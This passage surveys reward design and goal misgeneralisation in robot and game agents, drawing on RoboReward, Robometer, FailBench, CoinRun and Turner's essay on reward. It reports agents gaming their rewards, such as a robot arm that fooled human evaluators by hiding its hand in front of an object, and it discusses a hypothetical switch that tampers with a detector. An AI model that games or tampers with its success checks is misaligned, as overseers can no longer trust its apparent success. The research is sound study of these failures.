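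Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This worked because a single camera image doesn't directly show distance. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, which fixed this particular problem.

The evaluators' choices rewarded a certain appearance, which the robot could produce by putting its hand in front of the object. This explanation doesn't require the robot to have intended to deceive anyone. The reward itself was wrong, unlike in cases where an agent pursues the wrong thing even though the reward was right.

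### One model for many tasks

A classifier trained on pictures of mugs on coasters cannot judge whether a drawer is open, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can compare a video with any instruction. Over the past few years, researchers have used general models for this and have also trained specialized ones for robots.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models of different sizes to rate the outcome of an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most videos in the available datasets show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure from existing videos by cutting some short and giving others a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Adding these examples reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.45 points to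 0.85.

The larger model's average error was 0.67 points on 2,831 test episodes whose ratings people had checked, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini, a general model, came second with 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, scored 0.91.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also trains its model on comparisons. The model estimates progress at each moment, predicts whether the task is complete, and learns to tell which of two videos shows the better attempt. It is easy to say that a successful attempt was better than a failed one, even though it is often hard to say how much progress the failed one made, so comparisons let the model learn from failures that nobody has rated.

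The comparisons helped it separate good attempts from bad ones. On robots and scenes it had not trained on, a version that learned only from progress in successful videos gave successes a final score 0.08 higher than failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding comparisons raised the gap to 0.24, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.32.

### Robots trained on these rewards

Both groups used their models to train physical robot arms, starting from policies that had already learned from recorded robot data. The success rates below come from 20 test trials each, in percent:

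| Task | Before training | Person's reward | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5 | 75 | 50 | 10 | not tested |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 90 | 80 | 45 | not tested |
| One-stage task | 20 | not tested | 55 | not tested | 85 |
| Two-stage task | 20 | not tested | 20 | not tested | 70 |

The first two rows are from Lee and colleagues, and the last two are from Liang and colleagues. With only 20 trials, the difference between 50% and 75% on the monkey task could easily be due to chance. The last two rows used the smaller RoboReward model, which was less accurate than the larger one in Lee and colleagues' test. Even so, these results show that a robot can improve a great deal without a person judging each attempt. Training with Robometer on the one-stage task took 45 minutes or less, and people only had to put the objects back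 between attempts.

Liang and colleagues also found that RoboReward did worse because it often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. That score ended the episode, so the robot received its reward for the mistake and had no chance to correct it.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained only on rewards from a general vision-language model. The model often signaled success before the task was complete, and the agent learned to exploit these false positives and never solved the task.

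A detector's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect. Suppose a detector judges 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and the robot succeeds in 5 of its first 100 attempts. The detector will reward about 4 successes and 22 failures, so only 15% of the rewards go to successes. If the errors are random, the robot can still learn, because a success earns 0.77 on average and a failure 0.23. But if the detector always accepts one kind of failure, that failure earns 1 every time, and the robot gets more reward by failing that way than by doing the task.

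Once the robot has found such a failure, training makes it more common. The failure may still be too rare in a test set of ordinary attempts to affect the detector's accuracy.

### How good are the judges?

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, rather than being staged or created by editing. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. A random guess scores 0.50. These are five of the models:

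| Model | Average over datasets | Assembly tasks | Clips from the RoboReward dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Guardian (trained to detect failures) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but little better than guessing when the outcome depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", and a false "success" is a worse mistake for a reward than a false "failure". More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer explanations.

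All five models built to detect failures scored below every general model except the smallest. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found RoboReward more accurate than any general model. In the last column, Gemini 3 Flash beat RoboReward even on clips from RoboReward's dataset, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that a specialised model does best on data like its own, though that column covers only 69 clips. The tests also required different kinds of answers, and a model trained to rate clips from 1 to 5 may lose accuracy when it has to answer yes or no.

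Liang and colleagues' own test produced a third ranking. They scored models on 100 attempts using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses failures or raises false alarms. Robometer scored 0.81, the smaller RoboReward model 0.74, and GPT-5 mini, which had ranked second of 22 in the RoboReward test, only 0.33. Because rankings differ between tests, a designer can't safely choose a detector by how it ranked on a different robot.

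Results with newer models from October 2026 support this caution. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) adapted a vision-language model to judge attempts from ten video frames and a final image from any other cameras. On 268 attempts by a type of low-cost arm it had trained on, the adapted model's balanced accuracy was 95.2%, up from 88.1% before the adaptation. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, reached 93.3% with only four frames. On 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots, the adapted model scored 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% it had scored before the adaptation.

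The probabilities also became less reliable, which matters if they are used as the reward. They differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar arm and by about 15 on the unfamiliar robots. Chen did not train a robot on these rewards.

The wording of the instruction can also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives contradictory rewards for the same attempt when the instruction is reworded.

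### More views, a physical check or fresh failures

A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the simulated hand and the object. A better model can't recover evidence missing from a recording, but more views help whenever that evidence is visible from another position. Chen had a person label 200 clips from public datasets, and the outcome was ambiguous in 65 of them.

There is less evidence on how much extra cameras improve these detectors. Chen's model received the final images from extra cameras, but he did not measure their effect separately. When the model saw only final images, without the earlier frames, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure on the unfamiliar robots fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

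Navasardyan and colleagues made Gemini 3 Flash's judgments slightly more accurate by giving it a closer view. The model picked out the part of the image that would show whether the attempt had succeeded, then judged from that part alone. Its average accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, as the method corrected 223 wrong judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591, and a majority vote of three models was no more accurate, at 0.55.

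A force or touch sensor is the natural second check because it can detect contact more easily than a camera can. Hertweck and colleagues' reward for lifting a block required an active grasp sensor, so a hand held in front of the block would have earned no reward. But a grasp sensor can't tell one object from another, so it would have accepted the wrong objects that RoboReward accepted. Using a camera and a grasp sensor together could catch both mistakes.

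Suppose the detector from the earlier example gives a reward only if a force sensor also registers success, and the sensor accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures (invented figures). If the two err independently, 100 attempts with 5 successes produce about 3.7 rewards for success and 2.2 for failure. The share of rewards that go to successes rises from 15% to 63%. Navasardyan and colleagues tested the models only on images, although four of the datasets they used include force or sound recordings, so their results don't show how large the gain would be in practice.

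Extra cameras and sensors help with failures the designer can foresee. Retraining on the robot's own attempts, as in VICE, also covers failures that nobody thought of, such as the odd arm pose in the pushing task. But retraining works only after the robot has found those failures, and it can't help if a false success looks identical to a real one on camera. When the hand hides the object, the designer would still need another view or a sensor.

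The new examples also have to keep coming while the robot is learning. DeepMind (2017), which developed the clip-comparison method with OpenAI, reports that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent went on to reach situations nobody had judged, where the learned reward was sometimes too high. In one video game, the agent learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth because this earned more reward than winning or losing the point.

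## 2022 to 2026: tests of what trained agents seek

Even with a success detector that never makes a mistake, a robot rewarded for reaching a mug may have learned only to go to a particular place, if the mug was always there during training.

Saying that this robot seeks the mug could mean that its reward depends on reaching the mug, that it reaches the mug during training, or that it would still go to the mug if someone moved the mug. Anyone can check the first in the reward formula, and the success rate shows the second. Neither shows the third, so researchers have to change something and watch what the agent does. The best-known experiments of this kind used simulated agents in simple games, not robots.

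### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for measuring how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 steps.

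In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, appeared at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues kept the coin at the right-hand end of each level during training. Their agent saw the screen and received a reward of 10 for each coin. After training for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, it could get through them competently. The researchers then put the coin at random places that the character could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

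The reward formula was correct, since reaching the end of the level earned nothing without the coin. But during training, running to the end always led to the coin, so the rewards didn't favor seeking the coin over seeking the end.

A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the right, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

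In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. The coin may therefore have had some influence on that agent, though much less than the end of the level.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more random levels helped further. A rough calculation suggests why so few random levels had an effect. Going by the 55.50% baseline, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45% of the random levels, so it loses 0.02 × 0.45, or about 0.9%, of the available reward. That loss is small, but it gives the learning algorithm something to correct, whereas ignoring the coin loses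 no reward when the coin is always at the end.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The agents later went for coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the network that predicts the return. In a comparison of 950 images, its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, even though the same reward had trained both its policy and its critic.

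### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in mazes, where a mouse agent earned reward for reaching cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese after training, the mouse still went to the corner.

They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. Larger regions led to better results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So the small amount of variety that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough in another task.

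In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so the agent couldn't rely on location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach it. The training reward was equally consistent with "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing", so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape.

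The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

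The agent received no reward for collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect them partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests. Besides slowing learning, sparse rewards may therefore lead an agent to pursue a more frequent event instead of the goal.

### Capable, but of the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. If the agent gets stuck or moves at random, they call this a capability failure.

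They showed how to tell the two apart in a small grid world, using paths they generated themselves. A program calculated how probable each path would be if the agent were heading for some square, and if it were following a fixed rule about what lay in front of it. The program gave the first explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

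Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little further training or a suitable prompt would get it to do the task. Under their definition, the agent's behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one, but the agent need not have a desire or represent a goal internally.

In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When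 they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability.

The length of an episode can also hide what an agent has learned. In another of their games, agents earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. They could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after destroying the monsters, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

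Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in the language model Gopher, without using any rewards. They showed it ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, where the correct response was to request the values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it requested the value of 6. Similarly, a robot that had always needed to push boxes to compare their weights might learn to push a box even when the weight was printed on it.

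These reinforcement learners scored badly on the reward they had trained on, unlike the robot arm that fooled its classifier or Dexter when it tracked a bright window. A more accurate success detector would not have helped them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using two models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are worth reaching. Improving the first model normally makes the agent act more sensibly, but if the second is wrong, the same improvement can make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

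How often this happens in practice is unclear. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is.

### What navigation agents represent

Researchers can also check whether the network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, typically by training a second program to extract it.

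Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, studied simulated agents that searched for objects or travelled to given coordinates. They found that the agents' networks held information about which places the agents could reach, whether the target was visible and how far the agents had come from their starting point. Masking certain individual neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

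An agent's network may register that the target is visible without its policy using this information. For example, an agent could register the coin in CoinRun and still run past it. Masking neurons is a stronger test because it shows which neurons affect the agent's movements. But a drop in success wouldn't show that the masked neurons represented the goal, because a network that has lost part of its ability to avoid walls will also reach fewer targets.

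*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that could sense only their own movement. They had to travel to a point specified by its distance in two directions, and succeeded about 95% of the time in environments new to them. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used memories of about 1,000 earlier steps. The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, although the networks had no built-in tendency to form them. The maps were selective and depended on the task.

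These agents couldn't succeed by learning to go to one fixed place, because each new task had its own destination. A robot that searches for beds also has to find them in different places in different homes, but nearly all of those beds are in bedrooms, so it could do well by learning to look for bedrooms. Nobody would notice until it had to find a bed in a living room. Maksymets and colleagues inserted objects at arbitrary places in the training homes, which is equivalent to moving the coin.

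### Pushing instead of picking up

A robot rewarded only for the result can also learn to do a task in a way that nobody showed it. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One task, in a simulator for two-armed robots, was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After training with rewards, the robot pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push in a task that involved putting one object beside another.

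The reward was 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The program made eight attempts from the same starting situation and gave every action in an attempt the credit

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets a credit of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A successful push gets the same credit as a successful grasp, so whichever succeeds more often becomes more common. A reward for closing the gripper around the can would have favoured the grasp.

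If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the program discards the group. The robot therefore needs some successes to start from, which it got by imitating demonstrations. These are success rates in percent:

| Demonstrations per task | Can beside pot, before rewards | Can beside pot, after | Object to the right of another, before rewards | Object to the right of another, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
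| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 51.6 | 7.8 | 27.2 |
| 1,000 | 28.1 | 61.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 |

Li and colleagues show examples of pushing but don't count how often the robot pushed, so the gains can't be credited to pushing alone. The robot may also have become better at grasping. And although the demonstrations for these tasks included no pushing, the model had already been trained on other robot data, which may have included pushing.

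They call the push more efficient than the grasp. However, the reward had no term for speed, so a slow success within the time limit earned as much as a quick one.

Whether such a shortcut is acceptable depends on what the success condition leaves out. Pushing a sealed can across a table is fine if all that matters is where the can ends up. Pushing an open cup of coffee might spill it. Adding "nothing spilled" to the condition would then be better than requiring a grasp, because a robot can also spill coffee while carrying the cup.

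A shortcut may also depend on the simulator. Pushing relies on friction, which Aoyama and colleagues' robot had to estimate before striking a puck. Li and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and then tested them on physical arms, where average success over four tasks rose from 17.5% to 38.5% with the reward training. But those four tasks did not include either of the two in which they had seen pushing.

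SimpleVLA-RL may not suit every task. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL did poorly at folding a shirt and that training sometimes became unstable. The comparison comes from developers of a competing method, who also note that SimpleVLA-RL doesn't officially support one common type of model.

### When the instruction names another target

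Li and colleagues also tested simulated robots on changed targets. For each of three sets of ten tasks, they trained models on nine tasks and held out the tenth, then repeated this with different tasks held out. One group of models learned from success rewards and the other by imitating 450 demonstrations. All started from a model that had learned from one demonstration per task.

Reward training improved success on all nine held-out tasks. Imitation often reduced it to zero, even as the models got better at the tasks they were practising. When the held-out task was to pick up the bowl between a plate and a small dish, reward training raised success from 43.3% to 71.8%, while imitation lowered it by 10 points. The exception was putting a carton of milk in a basket, where imitation raised success by 16.8 points and reward training by 16.4.

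This is encouraging evidence that a policy trained on success can follow an instruction to go to a different object. But the starting model seems to have had one demonstration of each held-out task, so these tasks weren't entirely new. The experiment also compares rewards with imitation rather than different kinds of reward. A closer equivalent of the coin test would keep the instruction the same, leave the bowl's usual place empty and put the bowl somewhere it had never been in training.

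### Does an agent come to want its reward?

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led up to it, and that the agent doesn't necessarily learn to want the reward itself. If a robot receives a reward of 1 after steering towards a mug, training makes it more likely to steer towards mugs. That doesn't mean the robot cares about the reward, which it may be unable to observe.

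Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward to doing the task when it can't do both. If someone installed a switch that made the mug robot's success detector output "found", a reward optimizer would press it and leave the mug where it was. Turner argues that training of this kind won't make reward an agent's main goal.

The agent that followed the wrong partner fits this account, because it kept following that partner even though it could observe its rewards getting worse. This case shows that an agent doesn't have to pursue reward, but it doesn't rule out that some agents will.

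Critics replied that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. An agent that understands its situation well enough will earn more by choosing whatever leads to reward than by trying to do the task, at least where the two differ, so training should favour the agent that pursues reward. Turner's side answers that training can strengthen only what an agent does, so a robot that never touches the switch during training never gets a reward for touching it.

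That answer is weaker if the detector makes mistakes, because the robot may then be rewarded for something other than the task. Even so, a robot that fools its detector isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, because training may have reinforced an odd arm pose that triggers the detector without the robot representing the detector.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects this dispute to the coin experiment by treating interference with the reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The goal "get the reward" fits everything that happened in training, just as "run to the end" did. On this view, researchers have to find out by experiment which of the possible goals an agent learns, because the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't settle it.

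Other critics accepted the argument but said it was not new, since researchers studying learned goals had already pointed out that a trained system may not pursue the objective used to train it. Some also objected that "optimization target" can mean either what the learning algorithm increases or what the trained policy pursues. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* makes a related distinction between learning from feedback and choosing actions. A robot whose training ends before it is put to use only chooses actions from then on. If it keeps learning in someone's home, it does both, so the results of a test of what it pursues on the day it arrives may not hold a year later.

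In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to a family of methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model for planning. This family includes PPO, which trained the CoinRun agent. The argument doesn't cover a planner that works out the expected reward of each possible action and takes the best one, because reward is that planner's target. Kruzliak and colleagues' program planned this way when it chose whether to squeeze or weigh an object.

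Turner has since dropped one of his supporting arguments, which was that agents haven't yet learned about rewards early in training, so they don't pursue reward in a way that training could strengthen. Language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. He still expects that reinforcement learning alone won't turn them into reward optimizers. The robot that pushed the can was also built on a language model, but it never faced a choice between moving the can and getting the reward some other way.
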